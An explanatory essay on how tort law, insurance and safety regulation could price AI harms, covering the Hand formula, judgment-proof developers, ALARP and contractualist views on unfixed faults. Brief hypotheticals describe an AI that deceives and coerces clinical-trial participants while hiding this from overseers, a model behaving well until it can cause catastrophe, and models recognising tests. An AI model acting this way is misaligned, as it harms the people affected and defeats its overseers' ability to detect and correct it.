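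Users may gain far more from a model than they pay for it, and the developer's revenue doesn't capture that extra value. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that negligence suits general-purpose models better than strict liability does, partly because it takes more account of benefits to other people. A developer that follows this reasoning should count what users would lose from a restriction, but it shouldn't then add all of its own lost subscription revenue, because the estimate of users' losses already includes part of what they would have paid.

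The calculation should also include harm from any new faults the fix introduces. In *Harmful Precautions*, Perry (2024) argues that the usual version of the Hand formula has a basic flaw because it counts a precaution's cost to the party taking it but not the harm it may do to others. Suppose the filter in Fix A also blocks some security updates, exposing users to $5 million of expected harm from hackers. Under the usual version, the fix still looks worthwhile because the developer pays $4 million to prevent $8 million of harm. But once the new harm is subtracted, the fix prevents only $3 million of harm, so it isn't worth making.

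### How far courts use the formula

A developer that gets all of this right could still lose in court, because juries usually decide whether a defendant was negligent, and judges rarely explain the formula to them. Under California's standard instruction, jurors decide how "a reasonably careful person" would have acted in the defendant's situation. The version in Nakase Wade's *401. Basic Standard of Care* (2003) doesn't mention costs or probabilities.

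Kelley and Wendt (2002), in *What Judges Tell Juries about Negligence*, found that 48 of the 50 states had pattern or recommended jury instructions. They describe five meanings that scholars have given to the reasonable-person standard. One is weighing costs against benefits, and another is whether the defendant broke a safety convention of the community. Gilles (2001), in *On Determining Negligence*, describes a large gap between jury instructions and the opinions of appeals courts. The instructions typically leave the standard unexplained, while the opinions typically interpret it in terms of costs and benefits.

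Some cases follow the formula closely. *The Hand Formula's Unequal Inputs* (Jaeger, 2025) describes one in which a company sued its bank for paying forged cheques. The bank had examined the signatures on only a small random sample. Checking every signature would have cost about $125,000 more a year and caught few extra forgeries, if any, and the appeals court ruled for the bank. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula* (Atiq, 2026) gives an example with the opposite outcome. Maria Calles argued that the lighter maker Scripto should have spent $50 million on childproofing to avoid $200–270 million of harm from fires. The Illinois Supreme Court agreed that a jury could find the company negligent, and the parties settled.

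Scholars disagree about how typical such cases are. The American Law Institute's influential summary of tort law names the likelihood of harm, its severity and the burden of precautions as the primary factors in deciding whether someone took reasonable care. Steven Hetcher, a critic quoted by Jaeger, wrote that the formula "appears to have played almost no role" in countless jury decisions. Its defenders reply that jurors weigh costs against risks intuitively, even if nobody gives them the formula. Two years after the barge case, Hand warned that it is often impossible to put numbers on any of the three factors.

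Jaeger tested the defenders' claim in five experiments, in which 1,046 people read short negligence cases that stated the burden, probability and loss. In four of the five, participants judged defendants more harshly when the precaution was worth its cost, as the formula predicts. But a higher probability of harm led to harsher judgments in all five, whether or not the precaution was worth its cost.

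Some verdicts differed greatly from what the formula implies. In one case, the owner of a cricket field could have spent $14,400 on netting to prevent a 1% chance of a $600 injury. The expected harm was $6, yet 69% of participants found him negligent for not buying the netting. When Jaeger changed the owner to a company, the cost of the netting had no statistically significant effect on the ratings. That could be chance, since only one of the experiments had a company as the defendant, but it is discouraging for a developer that hopes to defend itself by showing that a fix was expensive. Jaeger cautions that participants read only short descriptions and that real trials may differ.

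The weight people give to probability creates a particular difficulty for AI developers. A developer's lawyer could truthfully tell jurors that the chance of a deletion was one in ten million per use. The victim's lawyer could reply, just as truthfully, that the developer expected 100 deletions a day. Both statements describe the same expected harm, but jurors may well react to them differently.

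Weil (2023), in *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, criticises the formula for leaving victims to bear the harm from "reasonable" risks. In the two-fix example, a developer that makes only Fix A has taken reasonable care, so the remaining $2 million of harm a year falls on the users who lose their files. Under strict liability the developer would have to compensate them, but it would make the same choice if it could afford to pay for all the harm it caused, since paying $2 million in compensation is cheaper than spending $6 million on Fix B.

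## What changes when the harm could exceed what the developer can pay?

A developer that has to compensate its victims has a reason to prevent harm, but only up to the amount it could pay. A party is judgment-proof if its assets are too small to cover the harm it may cause. Shavell (1986) pointed out in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that makes them liable for $100,000 the same as one that makes them liable for $30,000. Similarly, an electricity company with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of losses, because $100 million is the most it can lose.

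In Ramakrishnan's example, an AI developer with $5 billion has a model with a 2% chance of causing a $200 billion catastrophe if the developer takes no special precautions. A basic safety regime costs $10 million and cuts the chance to 1%. An advanced regime costs $50 million in total and cuts it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million in total and cuts it to 0.1%. The table shows the effect of moving up one level at a time.

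| Move up to | Extra cost | Cut in risk | Expected harm prevented | Expected saving to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1 percentage point | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $40 million | 0.5 points | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $150 million | 0.4 points | $800 million | $20 million |

All three steps are good value for society, since even the last prevents more than $5 of expected harm for each dollar spent. But a developer that can't lose more than $5 billion saves only $50 million in expected losses by removing a percentage point of risk. If it cared only about its own money, it would stop at the basic regime and leave a 1% chance of a $200 billion catastrophe.

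A richer developer would adopt a more thorough regime. The advanced regime is worth its cost to a company with more than $8 billion, and the comprehensive one to a company with more than $37.5 billion, which is far less than the possible harm. The largest AI companies are worth more than either amount, but much of a developer's value comes from investors' hopes of future profit, which could vanish after a catastrophe. The harm could also be much larger. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, and warns that someone might use AI to spread a worse virus.

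### Negligence or strict liability?

Scholars disagree about which liability rule handles this problem better. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) proposes a law that would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophes they cause. Strict liability alone would not change the sums in the table, because the developer would lose the same $5 billion in a catastrophe whatever precautions it had taken.

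Ramakrishnan argues that negligence works better near insolvency, because a careful developer can avoid liability. Suppose courts would accept the advanced regime as reasonable care. The developer could then spend $50 million on that regime and owe nothing. If it stopped at the basic regime, it would spend $10 million and face a 1% chance of losing $5 billion, for an expected cost of $60 million. So it would choose the advanced regime, which it would reject under strict liability.

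The advantage is limited, though. By the Hand formula, reasonable care here means the comprehensive regime. If courts required it, the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid an expected cost of $60 million, so it would stay with the basic regime. A lenient standard would therefore make this developer safer than the correct one would. Negligence lowers the wealth a company needs before it chooses to meet the standard, from $8 billion to $4 billion for the advanced regime and from $37.5 billion to $30 billion for the comprehensive one. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt both. That looks too optimistic for the comprehensive regime, since the developer's expected loss is only $100 million (a 2% chance of losing $5 billion) even if it takes no precautions.

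The argument for negligence liability is stronger when a precaution would limit the size of a catastrophe. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1% chance of catastrophe, but the catastrophe would cause $1 trillion of damage with the first release and $5 trillion with the second, which is more profitable. Under strict liability, the developer would lose everything in either catastrophe, so it would choose the more profitable release. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer took reasonable care. The company's lawyers could also use that possibility to argue for better safeguards.

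Economic models don't all favour negligence over strict liability. According to *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, strict liability leads to more care when precautions cost money rather than just effort. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) describes one relevant effect. A court can't take money that a company has already spent on safety, so safety is effectively cheaper for a company that would lose everything in an accident. But the effect is small when accidents are rare. If Ramakrishnan's developer spends an extra $40 million and the chance of catastrophe is at most 1%, the effect reduces the expected cost of that spending by at most $400,000.

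Another dispute is over whether releasing a model can itself be negligent. Gabriel Weil, who criticised the Hand formula for leaving victims with the cost of reasonable risks, argues in a 2026 manuscript described by Ramakrishnan that negligence law doesn't cover failures nobody knows how to prevent, because the developer hasn't neglected any reasonable precaution. Ramakrishnan replies that the release can be the negligent act. In a 1951 case about a cricket ball, the British judge Lord Reid wrote that if a ground was too dangerous for cricket, "it should not be played there at all". Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had defended itself by calling its model's harmful behaviour impossible to predict or prevent. This reply is a good answer to Weil's legal point, but a court that finds the release negligent after a $200 billion catastrophe can still collect only $5 billion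 if that is all the developer has.

### Punishing near misses

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) proposes making developers pay for uninsurable risks before a catastrophe happens, through punitive damages in smaller cases. In its example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives and coerces people into taking part, and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected harm of $2 billion. It therefore awards each participant $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

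Existing law makes such awards difficult. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, and courts are reluctant to award a high multiple of the compensation. Here the multiple would be 200. Weil argues that state courts or legislatures could change these rules. A jury would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that didn't happen. Weil responds that any policy for reducing catastrophic risk depends on such an estimate, and that a jury has the advantage of knowing how the system failed.

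The penalty also has to be larger when the risk is less likely to produce a near miss that ends in court. A $2 billion penalty makes the developer bear a $2 billion risk only if such a near miss is certain. If the chance is one in two, the penalty has to be $4 billion. Ramakrishnan's developer creates $2 billion of expected harm when it uses the basic regime. If the chance were below about 40%, the necessary penalty would exceed the $5 billion the developer can pay, and it would be judgment-proof again.

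Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that the method fails for catastrophes that are unlikely to give any warning. For example, a model might behave well until it had an opportunity to do enormous damage. Developers might also find cheap ways to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making the large ones less likely.

### Making other companies share the cost

Friedman proposes requiring the rest of the industry to pay whatever the responsible developer can't, an arrangement called shared residual liability. It resembles the funds that American insurers use to pay claims when a member goes bankrupt. Each company's share would depend on its level of risk, judged by factors such as computing power, model size and AI revenue.

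Suppose the other AI companies have $45 billion between them. Ramakrishnan's developer still has only $5 billion to lose, so it has no more reason than before to be careful. But its rivals have a reason to make it careful, because their expected payments would fall by $180 million if it moved from the advanced regime to the comprehensive one. The move costs the developer $130 million more than it saves, so the rivals could pay the difference and still expect to save $50 million.

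Friedman hopes companies would share safety tools and agree to outside audits, but each company would prefer the others to do the work, and none would want competitors inspecting its unreleased models. Friedman suggests an exemption from antitrust law to remove doubt about whether such cooperation is legal. The formula for dividing the bill also needs care. Computing power and revenue measure a company's size better than its safety, so a developer could double its safety budget and still owe the same share.

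Companies might take more risks if others would pay for their failures. Friedman's main safeguard is that the others pay nothing until the responsible company has paid all it can. Friedman also considers having them pay earlier, perhaps as a loan to the company, if its bankruptcy would interrupt important safety work.

### When insurance helps

Insurance can make a developer pay for a risk before anything goes wrong. But a company that may be unable to pay for all the harm it causes has little reason to buy it. In Shavell's 1986 example, someone with $30,000 who bought $100,000 of cover would spend 70% of the premium insuring losses they would never have had to pay. So a government that wanted developers to insure against catastrophe would probably have to require it.

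If Ramakrishnan's developer had to buy $40 billion of insurance, and the insurer charged exactly what it expected to pay out, the premium would be $400 million under the basic regime, $200 million under the advanced one and $40 million under the comprehensive one. Each improvement would then save the developer more than it cost, so the comprehensive regime would be the cheapest choice even though the insurance would cover only a fifth of the possible harm.

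Shavell showed in 2005 that the effect of compulsory insurance depends on whether insurers can observe how careful their customers are. If they can't, safer companies get no discount, and insurance protects careless companies from losses they would otherwise have borne. Requiring insurance can then work less well than barring companies with too few assets from the business, although a bar would also exclude some companies that would have done more good than harm.

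An insurer would have trouble judging an AI developer's safety from tests that the model may recognise as tests. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes insurers that audited customers and paid for safety research, and others that underpriced risks to win business or encouraged customers to tick boxes. It recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophic AI risks, preferably from one specialised insurer that the developers own together. A developer couldn't use an insurer that it alone owned, because it would still bear the risk. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which didn't fund the research.

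A single insurer wouldn't have to lower its standards to compete, but it might still be unable to pay if many linked claims arrived at once. Weil would require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. Under this proposal, a developer that could get neither the insurance nor enough capital from investors couldn't release its model, so in practice insurers and investors would decide which models the public could use.

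In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the nuclear industry's liability at the maximum insurance available to it (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*). Weil opposes a similar cap for AI because regulators know how to make reactors safe, but nobody yet knows how to do this for AI systems of any capability. Without rules that ensure safety, the developer's fear of having to pay matters more.

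### When nobody knows the probability

An insurer has to estimate the probability of a catastrophe to set a premium, and a jury would need such an estimate to set the punitive damages Weil proposes. For a catastrophe that has never happened, experts' estimates may differ by a factor of 100, with no data that could settle the disagreement. This is often called deep uncertainty.

A developer can begin with the same break-even check as for Fix A and Fix B. The comprehensive regime would still be worth its extra cost to society even if the estimated cut in risk were five times too high, and the basic regime would be even if the estimate were 200 times too high. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, recommends this kind of check, particularly when a company uses a calculation to show that it needn't do more.

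If experts' estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point, the developer can compare how much it could lose by choosing wrongly. For example, some experts might think the comprehensive regime would prevent $20 million of expected harm, while others think $2 billion. If the developer adopts the regime and the first group is right, the regime costs $130 million more than the harm it prevents. If the developer doesn't adopt it and the second group is right, the developer misses a net benefit of $1.85 billion. Under a rule called minimax regret, the developer makes the choice whose worst possible mistake is smaller, which here means adopting the regime. Not adopting it would be better on average only if the developer were at least 93% sure that the first group was right.

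Under this rule, anyone can justify almost any precaution by imagining a large enough catastrophe. They can also justify skipping a precaution by imagining that the delay will prevent the discovery of a vital medicine. The developer should therefore include only estimates supported by some evidence.

Irreversible harm gives the developer a reason to wait for more information. Suppose publishing a model's weights would bring $1 billion of benefits, but there is a 1% chance that the model has a dangerous ability that would cause $80 billion of harm. Publishing now is worth $200 million on average. If a three-month test could reveal the ability, and the delay would cost $50 million, waiting would be worth $940 million on average. The developer would gain less by waiting if it hosted the model itself, because it could release the model, watch how people used it, and withdraw it if necessary.

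Small chances of irreversible harm also add up. If a developer accepts a 1% chance of a permanent catastrophe with each release, it has about a 40% chance of causing one over 50 releases. At 0.1% per release, the chance is about 5%.

### Britain's gross disproportion test

British safety law favours precaution more than the Hand formula does. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a miner had died when part of an underground road collapsed, and the Court of Appeal had to decide what it meant to prevent danger as far as was "reasonably practicable". Lord Justice Asquith held that an employer could leave out a precaution only by showing that the money, time and trouble it required were in "gross disproportion" to the risk. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* still uses this definition to explain "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

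In the notation of the Hand formula, the employer must take the precaution unless

B > k × P × L

where k is some number above one. Neither the courts nor HSE have fixed it. HSE's rules of thumb, which come from a 1980s inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, put k at up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. Fix B, the retraining that cost $6 million and prevented $2 million of harm, fails the Hand formula. It would also fail with a factor of 2, but a factor of 10 would require the developer to make it.

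For a judgment-proof developer, the timing of the duty matters more than the multiplier k, because every step in Ramakrishnan's example is already worth its cost when k is one. A duty that applied before anyone was hurt, and that a regulator could enforce, would change the developer's behaviour. In *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) tells its inspectors to ignore whether a company can afford a safety measure. It also requires them to consider foreseeable risks that have never caused harm.

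Parts of this approach would suit AI well. ONR asks companies what more they could do to reduce a risk and why they shouldn't have to do it. It usually starts from established good practice, but when a risk is new and little good practice exists, it expects a more detailed argument from first principles. It doesn't accept a cost-benefit calculation on its own.

ONR's guidance is less suitable in how it treats other people's losses. A company can count its own expenses and lost profit, but not costs that fall outside its business. A fix that causes 100,000 needless refusals a day mostly hurts users. If the test ignored users' losses and multiplied the expected benefit by ten, it would require some fixes that did more harm than good.

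British ministers think the nuclear industry has become too cautious. The UK government's *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) criticises a public radiation target of 0.02 millisieverts, when the average person in Britain receives 2.6 a year from all sources. Lawyers have also criticised the rule that precautions must be taken unless their cost is "grossly disproportionate" to the risk. *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk* (Nail, 2025) quotes a 2011 judgment from the UK's highest court that called this test "an unjustified gloss" on the law. In November 2025, a government taskforce recommended requiring only that precautions be proportionate, a test that Nail's law firm had proposed. In March 2026, the government promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in law for the nuclear industry, and aimed to do so by the end of the year.

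### Aviation's limit of one in a billion

Aviation regulators limit the chance of catastrophe regardless of cost. American and European rules for large passenger aircraft require catastrophic failures, which would usually destroy the aircraft and kill people, to be "extremely improbable". Official guidance puts this at about one in a billion per flight hour for each type of failure. The rules also forbid designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe.

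The one-in-a-billion figure came from past accidents. Serious accidents had happened about once in a million flight hours, and about a tenth of them were due to failures of the aircraft's systems, or about one in 10 million hours. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse than that, and assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible catastrophic failures. Dividing the risk equally among them gave each failure a limit of one in a billion flight hours.

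Applying that number to each use of an AI system would be far too lax. It would allow any one of these failures about once a century in a fleet that flies 10 million hours a year, but about once a day in an AI system with a billion uses a day. Keeping the AI failure to once a century would require a limit of about one in 37 trillion uses. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 110 trillion tests without a failure to show that the system met that limit.

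Aviation regulators don't ask for such a demonstration even from aircraft software. They want failure rates for physical parts, but for software they rely mainly on strict control of how engineers write and check it. Kierans and colleagues describe the main standard, DO-178C, as requiring documentation and traceability throughout the software's life. Nobody can trace a language model's weights back to written requirements, as engineers can with flight software. The one-in-a-billion limit also covers faults but not sabotage, and an AI developer has to expect people to search for ways to cause a catastrophe.

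A limit on a model's total risk per year would avoid the problem of counting uses, but the risk would still be hard to measure. ONR combines numerical levels with the gross disproportion test. It treats risks above one level as unacceptable and rarely presses for improvement below another, but a company that meets these levels must still make any further reduction that is reasonably practicable. The same requirement would prevent an AI developer from using an uncertain estimate just below the limit as a reason to stop reducing risk.

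The ban on single points of failure is easier to apply to AI. Suppose an agent tries to delete the wrong files once in 100,000 sessions, and a separate system that delays deletions fails to stop one in 10,000 of them. If the failures are independent, users lose files once in a billion sessions. The developer could test the two parts separately, with about 300,000 and 30,000 trials without a failure, instead of testing them together with 3 billion.

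The calculation fails if the same mistake defeats both parts. That could easily happen if the second safeguard were another language model, since all 34 models in the clinical comparison got the same question wrong. A fixed delay or a backup that the agent can't reach would be less likely to fail from the same mistake. But these safeguards work only when there is still time to undo the action, so they wouldn't help once a model has given someone working instructions for a biological weapon.

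## Can leaving a failure unfixed be wrong even when the calculation favours it?

Suppose pharmacies use an AI agent to fill prescriptions for ten million patients. Each year, a known fault gives each patient a one-in-a-million chance of dying from a mix-up, so about ten die. At the US transport department's figure of $14.2 million per life, the expected harm is $142 million a year. A fix would cost $200 million a year, so under the Hand formula the developer can leave the fault alone. Several philosophers and legal scholars think leaving it unfixed could still be wrong.

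### The case for leaving some faults alone

The best argument for accepting a known fault is that the money could do more good elsewhere. If the same $200 million would pay for two other fixes that together prevent 20 deaths a year, a developer that insists on fixing the pharmacy agent lets ten more people die each year. Engineers' time is also limited, and while they work on one fault, the others keep causing harm. A developer that refuses to compare the options still chooses between them, but without knowing how much harm the other fixes would have prevented.

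The legal scholar Gregory Keating rejects deciding by cost-benefit analysis but sets out the case for it fairly. In *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, Keating (2018) quotes the economist Robert Solow, who defines the cost of a good thing as whatever people must give up to get it. That can include other people's lives. For example, many of us would spare no expense to rescue trapped miners, but the same money might save more lives if a mining company spent it on preventing accidents.

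The strength of the argument depends on what the developer would do with the $200 million instead. If it would spend the money on other fixes, it is giving up ten lives to save others, whereas if it would cut its prices or pay its shareholders, it is giving them up for many small gains. The Hand formula does not distinguish these cases, but most of the objections below are much stronger in the second. A developer that defends itself with this argument should therefore be able to name the other fixes.

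### Who gains and who bears the risk

Keating objects to weighing harms and benefits across a population as if it were one person, because one person's savings don't make up for another person's death. A car buyer might decide that an accident-avoidance system isn't worth its price, but that buyer both saves the money and runs the risk. Keating imagines a man who wants the danger of climbing K2 without the effort, and so fits his car with an external fuel tank that could explode in a minor collision. Economists would count the danger to other drivers, but they would weigh it against the man's enjoyment.

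Whether the people at risk share in the benefit makes a large difference. Endörfer (2025) discusses two examples from other philosophers in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*. In Aaron James's example, ambulances may break traffic rules, which puts everyone in slightly more danger, but anyone might need an ambulance one day. In Rahul Kumar's example, an Amish farmer who never flies lives under a flight path and loses an arm to falling aircraft debris.

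A programmer who gives a coding agent full access to a computer is like the ambulance's potential passengers, because the programmer benefits from faster work. A client whose records are on that computer is more like Jeb. The pharmacy's patients could be like either, depending on whether the agent makes their prescriptions cheaper or just makes the pharmacy more profitable. But even patients who benefit may not have consented, because many won't know that an agent is filling their prescriptions.

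Lack of consent also makes the price of a life less reliable. Viscusi points out that when people know about a risk and can refuse it, those who mind it least tend to accept it. This sorting can't happen when a defect is hidden. Some estimates of what individual workers require to accept a risk are equivalent to $20 million or more per life, and at $20 million the pharmacy fix would break even. Viscusi doesn't recommend using that figure for everyone, because it would overstate what most people would pay.

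### Could each person reasonably object?

Contractualists, who follow the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, ask whether a policy follows from principles that no individual could reasonably reject. People can object only on their own behalf, so contractualists don't add many people's small complaints together into a large one. They also hold that a person can't reasonably reject a principle because of a burden if every alternative would burden someone else much more.

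Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, quotes Scanlon's best-known example. Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones, who works at a television station, and is giving him extremely painful shocks. Freeing him would mean interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon would rescue Jones immediately, however many people were watching. Bertram, writing during the 2006 tournament, doubted that most people would agree.

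In Jones's case we know who is in pain, but nobody knows in advance which patients a rare fault will kill. Contractualists disagree about how to count the patients' complaints then. Some judge a policy ex ante, by the risk each person faces beforehand, while others judge it ex post, by the full loss that someone will eventually suffer.

At the official figure, removing a one-in-a-million chance of death is worth $14.20 to each patient. If the patients would have to pay $20 each for the fix, leaving the fault is better for each of them beforehand, and on the ex ante view none could reasonably object. But suppose 40 million other customers would pay instead, at $5 each. Each patient's complaint is then nearly three times as large as any other customer's, so the developer should make the fix, even though its total cost still exceeds its total benefit.

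On the ex post view, the developer should make the fix in both cases. With ten million patients, the chance that at least one will die is 99.995%. That person's complaint is about losing their life, and no one else loses more than $20.

| Result of making the fix | Hand formula | Ex ante view | Ex post view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each patient pays $20 | Leave the fault | Leave the fault | Fix it |
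| 40 million other customers pay $5 each | Leave the fault | Fix it | Fix it |
| 20 people die from other faults that the money would have fixed | Leave the fault | Depends on how widely their risk is spread | Leave the fault, if numbers can break a tie |

The last row repeats the opportunity-cost argument. Scanlon allows the number of people affected to decide the matter when people on both sides stand to lose something equally serious, though Endörfer notes that some contractualists disagree. If Scanlon is right, even the ex post view lets a developer leave one deadly fault unfixed to fix two others, but not just to keep prices low.

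Frick (2015) gives the main defence of the ex ante view in *Contractualism and social risk*. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out and criticises an example in which a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but leave each child with a paralysed leg. A second would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. If life with a paralysed leg is worth 8 out of 10, the first vaccine is worth 8 to each child and the second 9.99. Anyone who cared only about one child would choose the second. Frick argues that it is therefore the right choice for all of them, although about 1,000 will die. Scanlon originally held the ex post view but later changed his position, and Rüger says Scanlon credited an early version of Frick's article.

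Frick also describes a third vaccine, which would fully protect 999,000 children but certainly fail in 1,000 others, who can be identified beforehand by their genes. The expected number of deaths is the same as with the second vaccine, but Frick rejects the third because it offers those 1,000 children nothing.

The distinction matters for AI because failures often cluster on particular inputs. Suppose the pharmacy agent makes fatal mistakes only with the 10,000 patients who take a certain pair of drugs, and each of them has a one-in-1,000 chance of dying as a result. The average risk across all ten million patients is still one in a million, but each of these patients bears a risk valued at $14,200. On the ex ante view, their complaints would easily justify a fix that cost everyone $20.

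Rüger objects that the ex ante view makes too much depend on knowing who is in danger. He imagines 26 hostages in glass boxes. A villain will either shoot at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the woman inside, or shoot at the other 25, leaving those hostages disfigured but with lives still worth 9.5 out of 10. If you can see that the woman is Zeta, contractualists of both kinds would save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a one-in-26 chance of being the victim. The single shot then gives each hostage a slightly higher expected wellbeing (about 9.62 against 9.52), so the ex ante view favours killing whoever is in that box. Rüger finds no reason why making the glass opaque should matter.

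A developer could exploit this by choosing not to find out which patients take the two drugs. Frick's reasoning offers some protection because it excuses ignorance only within "justifiable limits" on the cost of finding out, which would hardly excuse skipping a cheap search of the prescription records. Steuwer's *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes another solution, which is to discount complaints only for real chance and not for ignorance of who will be hurt. A patient whose prescriptions were certain to trigger the fault would then have a full complaint, even if nobody had looked at the records.

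Endörfer raises a different objection, about compensation. Suppose ten million people live under flight paths, each with a one-in-a-million chance of an injury like Jeb's. An airline could pay $500,000 to anyone it injured, or give everyone 50 cents beforehand and the injured nothing more. Each policy has an expected value of 50 cents per person, so if the airline raised the advance payment to $1, paying in advance would be better on the ex ante view. Endörfer calls it callous to tell Jeb, after he has lost his arm, that he has already had his dollar. An AI developer would be offering a similar deal if it gave every user a small credit in return for giving up all claims.

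Endörfer prefers the ex post view and argues that full compensation makes it less restrictive than critics suppose. A developer might be allowed to leave a file-deletion fault unfixed if the developer could fully compensate each victim. No payment can compensate someone who has died, and for fatal risks Endörfer accepts some demanding conclusions, such as that planes perhaps shouldn't fly over people's homes.

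The ex post view also gives strange results when the number of people changes. Endörfer allows developers to discount a harm if it is unlikely that anyone will suffer it. If the pharmacy agent had only 100,000 patients, the chance of any death in a year would be about 10%, so its developer might be free to leave the fault unfixed. A hundred such developers would together cause the same ten deaths as the large one, and each patient would face the same risk, so it is hard to see why only the large developer should have to act. Suikkanen, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, tries to combine the two views by counting both the harms that occur and the risks people face.

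### Injuries that money can't repair

Keating's position depends on the kind of harm. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transport Co.*, a ship damaged the dock it stayed tied to during a violent storm. The court held that the owner was entitled to save the ship but had to pay for the damage. Keating thinks it was right to compare costs there, because money can replace a dock. He argues that fairness requires greater precautions beforehand when people could die or lose the use of their lungs, because money can't restore them afterward.

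He describes two standards in American law that are stricter than the Hand formula. Under the feasibility standard, common in workplace safety, a business must reduce significant risks as far as it can without endangering the activity itself. The safety standard leaves out cost. A 1996 law on pesticides in food, for example, requires "a reasonable certainty that no harm will result".

Keating finds something similar in a Wisconsin case about latex gloves. A hospital worker named Green used up to 40 pairs per shift and developed a severe allergy. Between 5% and 17% of American health workers had the allergy, according to trial evidence, but doctors didn't know about it when hers began. Keating thinks she would probably have lost under a cost-benefit test, because discovering the danger earlier would have been so expensive. She won because ordinary users don't expect protective gloves to make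 them seriously ill.

Under the feasibility standard, the pharmacy agent's developer would have to spend the $200 million if the service could survive the expense. But both standards apply only to "significant" risks, and a one-in-a-million chance may be too small to qualify. If so, Keating might ask for less than the ex post contractualists do. The 10,000 patients with a one-in-1,000 risk would have a much stronger claim to protection.

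The law professors Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner argue that no sound moral theory supports the feasibility standard. One awkward consequence of the standard is that a very profitable service has to spend more on a given risk than a struggling one, even though their customers are in equal danger. Keating replies that avoiding serious harm deserves priority over providing benefits, because an injury can take away a person's basic ability to act, and few benefits add as much. Tort law has a similar priority, since it generally forbids people to endanger others but doesn't require them to rescue anyone.

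That priority weakens the opportunity-cost argument if the money would otherwise go to a good cause unrelated to the developer's products. The developer can't excuse ten deaths caused by its own agent by pointing to twenty strangers it cured of malaria. But developers more often have to choose between fixing two faults of their own. Either choice leaves some people exposed to harm from the developer's products, so the priority of avoiding harm doesn't favour either group. In that case, fixing the fault that kills more people seems right.

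### Keeping quiet about a known fault

A developer could be right to leave a fault unfixed and still do wrong by hiding it. As Viscusi notes, people who don't know about a defect can't take precautions against it. If an agent wrongly deletes files for 100 people a day, and a notice leads a quarter of the users at risk to keep good backups, about 25 fewer people a day will lose their files. The notice costs almost nothing, so failing to give one is usually negligent under the Hand formula too.

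The developer shouldn't count lost sales as a reason to withhold the notice. Viscusi defines the right level of safety as the one customers would choose if they fully understood the risk, and customers who leave after reading the notice are making that choice.

Staying silent about a fault may also be wrong when it makes no difference to the outcome. Endörfer imagines a rule that lets people fire a revolver at a stranger's legs, with five of its six chambers loaded, provided they pay for any injury. Full payment wouldn't make this acceptable. He agrees with Kumar that people can reject some conduct because of what it is, for instance because it is discriminatory or threatens their autonomy. Hiding a deadly fault is arguably conduct of this kind, because the developer makes a decision about a patient's life that the patient would want to make. This would be true even if every patient would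 have stayed with the same pharmacy after being told.

Disclosure can also do harm. A detailed notice might show attackers how to trigger the fault, and a frightening one might lead patients to stop taking their medicine. Voorhoeve (2007) reworks an example of Scanlon's into a choice between two ways of warning people about a danger, each of which leaves a different person hurt. Whoever issues the warning has to be able to justify it to that person. For an AI developer, this could justify withholding the exact trigger until a fix is ready, or telling pharmacies a few days before the public, though it is a poor reason to conceal that the fault exists.

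### Why a defect may count for more than a missing safety feature

Viscusi compares two drivers. The first is choosing between two new cars, one of which has extra safety features that cost $100 and reduce the risk of death by one in 100,000. At $9.1 million per life, that reduction is worth $91, so the driver sensibly buys the cheaper car. The second already owns a car and learns that a defect has raised the risk by the same amount. Under the Hand formula, a $100 repair isn't justified either, but the first driver saved $100 by accepting the risk, while the second received nothing for it and is $91 worse off unless the manufacturer pays.

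People also dislike an added risk far more than they like an equal reduction. In a survey that Viscusi describes, shoppers would pay an extra $1.04 for a bottle of insecticide that reduced the risk of injury by five in 10,000. When the researchers asked what discount they would want for an equal increase, almost all refused to buy the bottle at all. When the researchers cut the increase to one in 10,000, 77% still refused, and the rest wanted $2.86 off. Per unit of risk, that is nearly 14 times what shoppers would pay for a reduction.

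Viscusi is unsure whether companies should give defects extra weight because of this. They shouldn't if people are exaggerating the danger, but the case for it is stronger if losing safety that people were relying on is a real additional harm. A newly discovered defect may also be a sign of others. Someone whose agent deleted the wrong virtual machines because nobody had forbidden it could reasonably wonder what else it would do unless told not to.

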